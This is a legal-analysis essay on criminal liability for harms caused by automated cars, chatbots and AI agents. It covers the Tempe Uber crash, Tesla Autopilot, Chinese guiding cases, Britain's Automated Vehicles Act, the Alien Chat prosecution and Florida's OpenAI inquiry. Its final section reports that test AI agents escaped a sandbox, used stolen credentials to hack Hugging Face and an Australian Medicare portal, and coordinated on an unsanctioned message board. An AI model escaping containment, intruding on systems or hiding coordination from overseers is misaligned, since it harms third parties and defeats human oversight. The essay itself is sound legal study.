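Vasquez had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time that the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had played a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at Uber's messaging program on a work phone on her knee. But she had told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet had recorded no interaction near the time of the crash.

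The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. A rough calculation supports this. When the software first detected Herzberg, she was about 350 feet ahead, and Vasquez had a clear line of sight. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the road allowed would have stopped within about 170 feet. By the time of the alert, the car was about 12 feet from her, too close to stop.

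### Why prosecutors charged Vasquez and not Uber

The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai county attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She returned the case to Maricopa and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office gave no further reasons.

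Her decision may have been legally correct, since courts have to decide whose acts and knowledge count as a company's before they can convict it. But she gave no reasons, so it is impossible to tell whether she thought that Uber had behaved reasonably, that it had not caused the death, or that Arizona law did not apply to it.

Polk also made her decision eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, which strongly criticized the company. In late 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, partly to run more cars. It had no dedicated safety manager. Its managers had caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones in less than a year, but they checked the cabin videos only occasionally, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. The agency named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor oversight as a contributing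 factor. It makes such findings to prevent accidents and does not determine legal liability.

Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday (2023) reports that the conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer answered that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was "not a question of if but when".

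The lawyer's point was a good reason for a lighter sentence but a weak defence. Two people can both cause a death, and one person's carelessness does not normally excuse the other's. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which could have helped her argue that her lapse was not gross. That argument would have been hard to sustain if a jury believed she was watching television. It would have been stronger for a driver who stared at the road without taking it in.

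### Kevin Aziz Riad and Tesla's Autopilot

The California case comes closer to that situation. On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, which keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front. When the freeway turned into an ordinary street, the Tesla continued at 74 mph, went through what a witness said was a red light, and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez.

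At a preliminary hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that Riad had switched on Autopilot about 20 minutes before the crash and had neither braked nor steered before the impact. His hands were on the wheel, so the car gave him no warning. Courthouse News' *Judge orders trial in Tesla autopilot manslaughter case* reports that the prosecutor argued that doing nothing at that speed showed "a reckless disregard" for other people. The defence replied that without the crash, Riad would only have received a ticket. Riad had not been drinking or taking drugs.

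Krisher and Dazio (2022) report that the charging documents did not mention Autopilot. Prosecutors could treat Riad as an ordinary driver because he remained legally in charge of the car while using Autopilot. He pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence. He had faced more than seven years in prison but received probation in June 2023. According to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*, the sentence included 90 days of house arrest.

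A judge later ordered the driver to pay more than $23,000 to the victims' families, who had also sued Tesla. On the same day, Tesla recalled over two million cars to fix the system meant to make drivers pay attention. Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023) quotes a lawyer for one of the families as saying the recall would probably have prevented the crash if it limited Autopilot to freeways.

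The recall makes Riad's case harder than Vasquez's, though it does not show that he was innocent. He had passed the car's only test of attention, which checked his hands and not his eyes. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quoted in The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023), said one could argue that Tesla's engineers should know people will come to trust such systems too much. If so, the company could also have foreseen the driver's lapse.

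Both defendants accepted plea deals, so no jury decided how closely a person must watch a machine that usually works, and neither case set a precedent on that point. But the cases show that prosecutors are willing to bring felony charges, and that judges may consider probation enough when the defendant meant no harm.

### Drunk drivers in China

Chinese courts have since convicted several people who relied on assisted driving while drunk. The most important judgment concerns a man surnamed Wang in Zhejiang province. He fitted a device that imitated a hand on the steering wheel, turned on assisted driving, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. Police found him after the car stopped in the middle of a road. In September 2025 a court jailed and fined him for dangerous driving.

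The defendant had not been physically controlling the car, so the court had to decide whether he was driving. On 13 February 2026 the Supreme People's Court endorsed the conviction as a "guiding case". The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026) quotes its reasoning that the assistance system "cannot replace the driver as the primary driving subject". Guiding cases are not formally precedents, but lower courts should refer to them when the facts are similar, and a former judge cited by the Supreme People's Court Monitor calls them "de facto binding".

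Other cases followed the same pattern. The Chinese news outlet Internet Info Agency (2026) describes a Jiangsu man named Duan who slept while his car travelled more than 100 kilometres. The car then stopped in a motorway lane and caused a collision that injured several people. Duan received a month and a half in detention and a fine. Internet Info Agency's *Wuhan’s First Drunk Driving Case Involving L2 Driver Assistance System* (2026) reports that a Wuhan court also punished a driver whose car had stalled at an intersection while he slept.

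These drunk-driving judgments do not establish how attentive a sober supervisor must be. Drunk driving is a crime in China even if nobody is hurt, and a blood test proves most of it. Once a court decides that the person who switched on the system is the driver, it does not have to consider how attentive that person should have been.

The rule also depends on the level of automation. All these cars had assistance systems that require constant human attention. According to Caixin Global's *China’s Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026), the guiding case keeps primary responsibility with drivers until full autonomy arrives. Pi Yong argues in *On the Criminal Liability of Producers of Self-Driving Cars* that the law should not demand too much of the person in the driving seat of a car that does drive itself. He thinks that, unless legislators create a specific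 rule, someone who fails to take over from such a car does not commit China's offence of causing a traffic accident. He proposes a new system of criminal responsibility centred on manufacturers.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for the failures of complex systems tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what happened. Her term comes from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

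One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light in the control room misled operators into thinking that an open valve was closed, but early accounts emphasised the operators' errors. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand and stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that automation had taken away much of the pilots' practice at flying and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

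Vasquez fits this pattern only in part. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she was not misled about the danger, and she could have prevented the death by looking up a few seconds earlier, so her conviction did not simply blame her for the company's failings. Elish's argument applies better to the overall outcome, in which the only person convicted was the one with the least power over the software, the crew size and the disabled brakes.

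Charging the supervisor exposes a weakness in negligence law. Prosecutors usually start with the person closest to the death, whose fault may take seconds to see on video, while a company's fault may be spread over dozens of design meetings. A company can also make the supervisor easier to prosecute by writing into its manual that the supervisor must always pay attention, whether or not people can.

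### How people divide the blame

Elish's historical examples cannot show how common this tendency is, but psychologists have tested it by asking people to judge hypothetical crashes. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) described crashes that each killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver that controlled it and a secondary driver that could override the primary driver. The researchers varied whether each driver was a human or a machine.

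In some versions, the primary driver would have avoided the pedestrian, but the secondary driver wrongly took over. Participants mostly blamed the secondary driver, whether it was human or machine. In other versions, the primary driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both had made a mistake. When one was human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less.

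The second situation is essentially the Tempe crash. Awad and his colleagues inferred that juries might react too weakly to faulty software, and that legislators rather than juries should set safety standards. Their results support the first point only indirectly, because participants rated blame after reading a short description, whereas a jury hears days of evidence and has to apply a legal test.

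Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) examined whether people blame the human because they assume the human could easily have intervened. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to prevent the crash, yet still placed most of the blame on the driver. This is closer to Elish's claim, since it suggests that people may blame a supervisor even when they see that the task was unreasonable.

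The bias does not favor machines in every situation. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies that compared automated cars with human drivers who made mistakes in similar circumstances. People blamed the automated cars more. A machine may therefore attract more blame than a person when it drives alone, but less when a human supervises it. That makes a supervisor valuable to a company even if the supervisor rarely prevents a crash.

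### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Parliament has tried to settle in advance when a person stops being responsible for the driving. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in England, Scotland and Wales, ministers can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Riad's Tesla and Uber's test car both depended on constant human attention, so neither would have qualified, and their drivers would have had no special protection.

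The Act creates the role of "user-in-charge" for an authorised car that may still need a human driver at times. The user-in-charge is the person in the car who is able to take control while the self-driving feature is on. If the car speeds, runs a red light or kills someone through bad driving, the user-in-charge does not commit a driving offence.

The immunity covers only the way the car drives. The user-in-charge remains responsible for matters such as insurance and being fit to drive, so someone who slept off a drinking session as Wang did would still face prosecution in an authorised car. The immunity also excludes some parking offences and unpaid tolls.

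The car can issue a "transition demand" for the user to take over. When the time allowed for this runs out, the user is again responsible for the driving, even if they have not touched the wheel. The demand must be noticeable and leave enough time to prepare, and the car must be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact, like the one in Tempe, would be far too late to meet these requirements. Courts may still have to decide whether a particular user had a fair chance to respond.

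Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure the car continues to meet the required standard. Cars that run without a user-in-charge also need a licensed operator. If a car breaks traffic rules, the regulator can order changes, impose financial penalties, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. These are regulatory measures, and the Act does not make the company guilty of causing death by dangerous driving merely because its car drove dangerously.

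The main criminal offences for companies are giving the authorities false or misleading information relevant to safety and withholding information they had to provide. The maximum sentence for an individual is two years in prison, or 14 years for the aggravated offence, which applies when someone dies or is seriously injured.

These offences would cover something like the misleading summary in the minibus case if its author had left the 10% error rate out of a safety file that the law required. They would not cover a company that honestly disclosed a poor safety system which the regulator then approved. The Act addresses that possibility through its authorisation test, which requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

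China's legislature is considering a similar division. In August 2026 it gave a first reading to a revised Road Traffic Safety Law. The draft would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while a car is driving itself, unless the company proves that the violation had nothing to do with the self-driving function, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). An unofficial guide, Newly Possible's *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions*, indicates that the ordinary rules would still apply to drivers who use only assistance systems. The draft therefore would not have changed the result for Wang. It deals with traffic violations and leaves open who would be guilty of a crime if a self-driving car killed someone.

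The British immunity depends on further regulations and on the authorisation of individual vehicles. In June 2025 the government said it would implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward to spring 2026 small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services, which use a separate permit scheme. On that timetable, no one behind the wheel in Britain could rely on the user-in-charge immunity before the second half of 2027.

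## Charging the people who build the system

In Britain, a prosecutor normally has to rely on general criminal law to convict an engineer or manager personally, because the Automated Vehicles Act does not make them criminals just because a car drove badly. If nobody meant any harm, the likely charge is negligent injury or killing through careless design or testing, or through failure to recall a dangerous product. If a user deliberately uses the system to commit a crime, the charge is aiding that crime, and the prosecution has to prove much more about what the makers wanted.

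### The leather-spray case

The leading German case on criminal liability for products is the *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990). The Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest criminal court, upheld the convictions of four managers who had failed to recall a spray for waterproofing shoes.

From late 1980, customers reported coughing, fever and trouble breathing after using the company's sprays. Doctors regularly found fluid in their lungs, and some needed intensive care. The company found no manufacturing fault. It removed the silicone oil and went back to an earlier supplier of another ingredient, but the reports continued.

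On 12 May 1981 the managers held a special meeting. The head of the laboratory told them that nothing so far suggested the sprays were toxic, and recommended outside tests and better warnings on the cans. The managers agreed to consider a recall only if the tests revealed a "genuine product defect" or a "demonstrable consumer risk". The tests never identified a harmful substance, and more people fell ill. The company recalled the sprays in September 1983, after the federal health authorities intervened.

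On appeal, the managers disputed that the sprays had caused the illnesses. The judges held that the prosecution does not have to explain why a product is harmful if it can rule out the other possible causes. The illnesses had followed very similar courses, and animals exposed to the same formulas had suffered comparable lung damage. This reasoning could help prosecutors in cases involving neural networks, because they may be able to prove that the software caused a crash without explaining how it reached its decision. But ruling out other causes is harder on a busy road, where the weather and other drivers may have contributed.

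In ten cases, the companies had made or sold the can after the meeting, and the judges treated this as the managers' own act. In the other 32, the can was already in the shops, so the managers could be liable only for an omission. The judges held that people who wrongfully put a dangerous product on the market have a legal duty to avert the harm it threatens, if necessary by recalling it. They considered the sale wrongful because the law generally forbids creating dangers that will injure people unless someone intervenes. On that reasoning, even a developer who tested a system carefully before release might have to withdraw it later.

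The Bundesgerichtshof held that each manager had to do everything possible and reasonable to bring about a recall. A manager who did not try was liable, whatever the others would have done. Otherwise, all of them could have escaped liability by arguing that the others would have outvoted them.

The meeting also made the offence more serious. The managers were guilty only of negligence for four earlier injuries, but for the 38 that followed they were guilty of dangerous bodily injury, an intentional crime for which dolus eventualis is enough. Two managers received suspended sentences of eighteen months, one received a suspended sentence of one year, and the fourth was fined. The trial court had also fined the head of the laboratory for aiding them with poor advice, but the appeal judges acquitted him.

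### Foreseeability and accepted risk

The leather-spray managers had reports of a particular danger, whereas the developers of a learning machine may know only that it will sometimes do something unexpected. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) argues that this unpredictability can count against a machine's makers. Anyone who lets a self-teaching robot interact with people can foresee that it might get out of control and hurt someone, and this alone may make them negligent.

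Taken literally, this would make every developer of self-driving cars a potential defendant after the first fatal crash, even if the cars were much safer than human drivers. Gless and colleagues therefore propose that, because many robots benefit society, operators should be criminally liable only if they fail to take reasonable measures to control the risk. The same reasoning supports this limit for developers.

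The limit, a version of permissible risk, seems right, but a system's average safety does not show that its makers took reasonable measures. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars kills half as many people per mile as human drivers. That is a good reason to allow the fleet on the road, but it does not excuse a manager who learns that the cars often fail to detect cyclists when the sun is low and puts off a simple repair, because society would get the same benefit if the fault were repaired.

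A risk that was acceptable at the time of sale can also become unacceptable later. The leather-spray company had long sold the same products without such complaints, and its managers became criminally liable because of how they responded once complaints arrived. A developer of self-driving cars may be able to respond much faster, since it can collect data from every car and switch off a feature remotely. Waiting for proof of a defect, as the managers did, would also be a mistake. Engineers may never be able to explain fully why a neural network made an error, but they can often restrict its use in the conditions where errors occur.

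American prosecutors have found it difficult to convict manufacturers over dangerous designs. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, describes how Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. The prosecution argued that executives had known of the danger and ignored it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

A jury convicted Marjorie Knoller, a California dog owner, of murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or threatening in about thirty earlier incidents. The state's Supreme Court later held that someone who kills without intending to is guilty of murder only if they were aware that they were endangering someone's life. Just Security concludes that the liability of an autonomous system's maker may depend on how predictable the particular harm was and how the maker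 responded to warnings.

It also treats the Tempe crash as an example of how hard it is to charge engineers when the harm was not clearly foreseeable. That reads too much into the unexplained decision not to charge Uber, because it is foreseeable that people will cross a road away from a crosswalk. If Uber's engineers had a good defence, it was probably about causation or who was responsible for which decision.

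### Causation and the engineer in the minibus case

Causation is harder to prove against developers than against operators, because developers are usually further from the harm. Months or years may pass between a design decision and an accident, and in that time the buyer may change the settings, skip an update or use the system in conditions it was not built for.

Many people contribute to the design of an autonomous system. In the Tempe case, different people may have made the decisions about the braking delay, the software's handling of pedestrians and the smaller crew. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular person made one of these decisions carelessly and that a better decision would have saved Elaine Herzberg. The leather-spray rule on joint decisions helps the prosecutor only against people who had the power to decide, and a junior programmer usually lacks that power.

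Other people's later choices can break the causal link between a developer's conduct and the harm. In English law, a free, deliberate and informed act by another adult usually breaks it. A developer is therefore less likely to be held responsible if the operator understood the danger and went ahead anyway.

The engineer in the minibus case knew of the danger at dusk and reported it, as a careful engineer should. It is hard to identify any negligence unless the engineer had a further duty to check what reached the commander. Convicting the engineer because the report proves knowledge would also give other engineers a reason to test less or write less down.

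The case would be different if a manager at the developer had withheld the report to win the contract. The manager would have been at least careless, and the commander's decision to use the munition might not break the causal link, because the commander did not know the facts. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the commander would have acted differently if told. If the operator had learned of the 10% figure from another source and still launched at dusk, the manager would have a much stronger defence.

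The leather-spray judgment would matter most if, after delivery, the army had told the developer that the munition made errors at dusk. Managers at the developer who then did nothing would be in much the same position as the managers who left the sprays in the shops. But they might not have to recall the munition, because an army that receives a clear warning can stop launching it at dusk. Better labels were not enough to clear the leather-spray managers, because their customers could hardly protect themselves against a product that was dangerous in normal use.

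### Helping a user commit a crime

In *Generative AI and criminal law*, Panattoni (2025) separates "malicious" uses of AI, in which someone intends a crime, from "dangerous" ones, in which a lawful system causes unintended harm. She suggests that people who build a platform so that users can commit crimes, such as making fake nude images without consent, could be accomplices to those crimes. That conclusion is harder to reach for people who build a general-purpose model, which most people use lawfully.

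In the United States, an accomplice must usually do something to further the crime and must want it to succeed, so knowing that some customers are criminals is not enough. German law is less demanding in principle, because an accomplice who accepts that a crime may follow can be found to have acted intentionally. But when the provider of an ordinary business service thinks a crime is merely possible, German courts generally convict only if the risk was so high that the provider in effect sided with a customer who was clearly inclined to commit it.

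Just Security compares two American prosecutions to show how courts might infer purpose. Backpage was a classified advertising website, and many of its ads were for prostitution. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. The officers were not formally charged as accomplices on the main counts, but the prosecution had to prove an intent similar to an accomplice's. FedEx faced charges for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite official warnings, but prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial without explaining why. The last column of the table applies the comparison to a chatbot.

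| Evidence of purpose | Backpage | FedEx | Maker of a general-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific the help was | Staff rewrote illegal advertisements and coached the advertisers | It shipped parcels as it did for any customer | The software may give detailed answers, but staff may never see them |
| Who benefited | Mainly people selling illegal services | Mostly lawful customers | Mostly lawful users |
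| Whether the business was designed around the crime | It pursued the market after a competitor left | It did not tailor its service to illegal pharmacies | Usually not |

A chatbot can give a criminal help as specific as Backpage's, even when its makers have no more criminal purpose than a delivery company. A detailed answer shows what the software can do, but it is weak evidence of what an engineer wanted unless the engineer designed the system to give such answers.

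### The Alien Chat developers

Prosecutors in Shanghai had direct evidence of such a design in the case of Alien Chat, an AI companion app with 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid a total of about 3.63 million yuan ($520,000). Police arrested the app's two developers in April 2024. In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*.

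The charge was producing and disseminating obscene material for profit, under Article 363 of China's Criminal Law. Investigators examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 (29%) as obscene. The court relied heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions developers give a language model before a conversation begins. The developers had written that "explicit sexual content is allowed" and that the model could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". Their review process covered only the characters' background stories, not the conversations.

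The developers appealed. They said they had changed the prompts to make conversations livelier and meet users' emotional needs, and one of their lawyers argued that the foreign models behind the app tended to produce explicit replies anyway. The defence asked for experiments to test this. In early 2026 the appeal was still pending before the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court, which had postponed the hearing to obtain expert opinions.

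Experts could run the same conversations with and without the developers' instructions. If the model produced explicit replies almost as often without them, the instructions would not have caused most of the obscene content. This would weaken the court's reasoning but might not lead to an acquittal. The instructions would still be evidence that the developers welcomed such content, and the developers still sold access to the service.

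The law professor Yan Erpeng doubts that the developers should be liable as "helpers" when prosecutors have not charged the users. But the court convicted the developers of producing and disseminating the material themselves. This weakens his objection, because accomplice liability normally depends on a user's crime, whereas this charge did not. The judgment is therefore a poor model for cases in which a user independently decides to commit a crime. The lawyer Xu Hao defends the court's approach, arguing that the platform was open to the public even though each chat looked private.

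### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. A year later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that, by Uthmeier's account of the chat logs, the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus.

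Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

Florida's standard jury instructions require an accomplice to have a conscious intent that the crime be committed. A gun-shop assistant who answered questions like Ikner's would be guilty of murder if they understood the plan and wanted to help, but not if they suspected nothing. Much would therefore depend on what else Ikner wrote.

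Even if the logs made his plan obvious, ChatGPT is not a person, and prosecutors cannot simply treat an engineer as having known whatever the software might be said to have understood. They would have to prove that someone at OpenAI intended to help him, or find a way to convict the company. The subpoenas asked for OpenAI's policies on threats and on reporting crimes, lists of its managers and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. According to News From The States, prosecutors hoped to learn which staff had designed and enforced the policies and what people knew.

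OpenAI denied responsibility, as Fortune (2026) reports. In a statement quoted by WPTV, the company said that after learning of the shooting, it had identified an account believed to be Ikner's and passed the information to the police. If no employee had seen the conversations before the shooting, nobody at OpenAI could have intended to help with it. If an employee had seen them and failed to report them, the failure would be an omission, so the prosecution would have to identify a duty to report as well as an intent to help.

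A charge of manslaughter by culpable negligence would not require proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting. But the prosecution would have to prove that a grossly careless decision about ChatGPT caused the deaths, even though someone else deliberately chose to kill. The defence would probably argue that Ikner could have found the same information elsewhere. An individual conviction on either theory looks unlikely without evidence that someone ignored a specific warning.

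The investigation was still under way on 8 September 2026, when Uthmeier proposed new penalties for chatbot companies (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). No charges against OpenAI or its staff were publicly known in early December.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, accusing them of ignoring safety warnings and misleading the public about ChatGPT's dangers (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The claims include negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance, so the state can win without proving that anyone intended to help a murderer. It seeks damages and an end to the practices.

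A federal judge sent Florida's suit against OpenAI back to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction against the company. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion cites children's use of ChatGPT and several incidents, including hacking, in which OpenAI's models bypassed safety restraints. OpenAI replied that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Digital Policy Alert (2026) still listed the motion as undecided in November.

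Victims have also brought civil claims. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one of them, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A ruling on that argument would not decide the criminal case, but a finding that OpenAI had no civil duty to warn would make a prosecution for failing to warn much harder to justify.

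## Hacking by AI agents and the problem of intent

In the Florida case, prosecutors can accuse OpenAI of helping a human attacker. There was no human attacker in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. Such agents are autonomous systems, usually built on a language model.

These intrusions are the clearest civilian test yet of whether a responsibility gap exists. A person who did the same things would almost certainly be guilty of hacking, but the main hacking offences require intent, and nobody at the company seems to have intended the intrusions.

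### The intrusions

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public models. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials.

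The larger attack came in July, when OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that should have kept them off the open internet. Agents escaped through a software flaw and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed to complete a task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), METR found that more than 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

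Other developers have since reported similar incidents. According to AP's *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Meta said a "misconfiguration" had allowed a model to reach the internet and hack another company, and Google made a similar disclosure.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

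The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. A person commits its broadest offence if they intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or go beyond the access they have, and so obtain information. The table applies this offence to the attack on Hugging Face.

| What the prosecution must prove | If a person had carried out the attack | When agents did so without instructions |
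|---|---|---|
| The computer was a "protected computer", which covers almost any computer connected to the internet | Yes | Yes |
| The defendant accessed it without authorisation | Yes, by using stolen credentials | Only if the law treats the agents' access as a person's or the company's |
| The defendant thereby obtained information | Probably, since reading a file is enough | Probably, with the same condition |
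| The defendant intended the access | The break-in itself would prove it | No known evidence that anyone at OpenAI did |

A prosecutor could deal with the second condition if someone had wanted the break-in. Federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had done it themselves, so a hacker cannot escape liability by leaving the work to software. But the prosecutor would still have to prove that the person acted wilfully, which raises the problem of intent again.

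An early case under the Act involved Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University. In November 1988 he released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had expected and crashed machines across the early internet. Morris argued that he had not meant to do any damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. Someone who intends a break-in therefore cannot use the software's unpredictability as a defence, but as far as anyone knows, OpenAI's staff did not intend one.

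Other offences in the Act punish damage, and two of them require less fault. One requires only recklessness about the damage, and the other requires no fault about the damage at all. But both apply only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation, so the lower standards do not help a prosecutor who cannot prove that. Another offence covers people who send out harmful code or commands, and it requires them to cause the damage intentionally.

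A conspiracy charge fails for a similar reason. Conspirators must be legal persons who agree to commit a crime, and an AI agent is not a legal person. If 1,200 people had used a secret message board to plan a break-in, their messages would be excellent evidence of a conspiracy, but the same messages between AI agents would not establish one.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 how odd this result is. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) quotes his suggestion that readers replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any long report on the incidents. The report would then resemble, he said, "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

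Ohm's comparison is convincing about the conduct, but it leaves out the difficulty with the mental element, because replacing the agent with an employee supplies a human mind. An employee who spends two days breaking into another company obviously intends to do so, and that employee's guilt might make the company guilty. Even if a court accepted Hallevy's view that software can have knowledge and intent, these would belong to the agent and not to any engineer or manager. Ohm himself told the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws.

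Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told CyberScoop that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present statute. The department's guidance supports his view, because it requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant already knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. An engineer who believed the agents were confined to a test environment did not know they were accessing Hugging Face.

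The Act also lets victims sue, but this does not fill the gap. They must show a violation of the Act, and it expressly rules out claims under this provision for negligently designed software.

### Whether repeated accidents amount to intent

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in privacy and AI governance, told CyberScoop that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its models might behave this way. After the second, third or fourth, he said, it would be hard to deny that the company acted at least knowingly.

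He is right that the incidents limit what developers can claim not to have foreseen. The same reasoning counted against Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs had threatened people many times before they killed a neighbour. After several incidents, a company knows that its agents *can* break into other people's computers. That makes a good case for recklessness, but the CFAA has no offence of recklessly accessing a computer.

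Large numbers strengthen his argument. Suppose that one test run in ten million ends in a break-in. An engineer who starts a single run has almost no reason to expect a break-in, but a manager who authorises a billion runs should expect about a hundred and can be practically certain of at least one. The manager is in the same position as the officer who plans fifty launches of a munition with a known error rate. A billion runs is a plausible figure, because OpenAI's search for past incidents covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age.

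Even so, the manager would probably not be guilty under the CFAA. The original 1984 law punished anyone who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation. Congress changed the word to "intentionally" in 1986, and the Senate committee responsible explained that the result had to be the person's "conscious objective". A manager who regards break-ins as an unwelcome side effect of testing does not have that objective, even if the manager is certain they will happen. Kajunju's argument may therefore establish that the manager acted knowingly, but this offence requires intent.

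The order of events also makes the prosecution's case harder. The Medicare breach came first, but OpenAI's security team documented it only in August, after a retrospective review, so it could not have served as a warning before the attack on Hugging Face in July. There may have been other warnings. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a civil suit in November, alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources.

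The outcome of a criminal case could depend on whether someone ignored a sign or missed it. Someone who missed it was at most careless. Someone who saw that an agent was inside another company's system and left it running is hard to distinguish from someone who intended the access. American courts also treat a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An employee who switched off an alert to avoid finding out where the agents had gone might fall under that rule, but a team that had never built a proper alert would not. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If no one at the company knew sooner, the best theory for a CFAA prosecution fails.

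### Australia's offence of unauthorised access

The obvious Australian charge is unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. It carries up to two years in prison. The prosecution must prove that the defendant caused the access or modification, intended to cause it, and knew that it was unauthorised.

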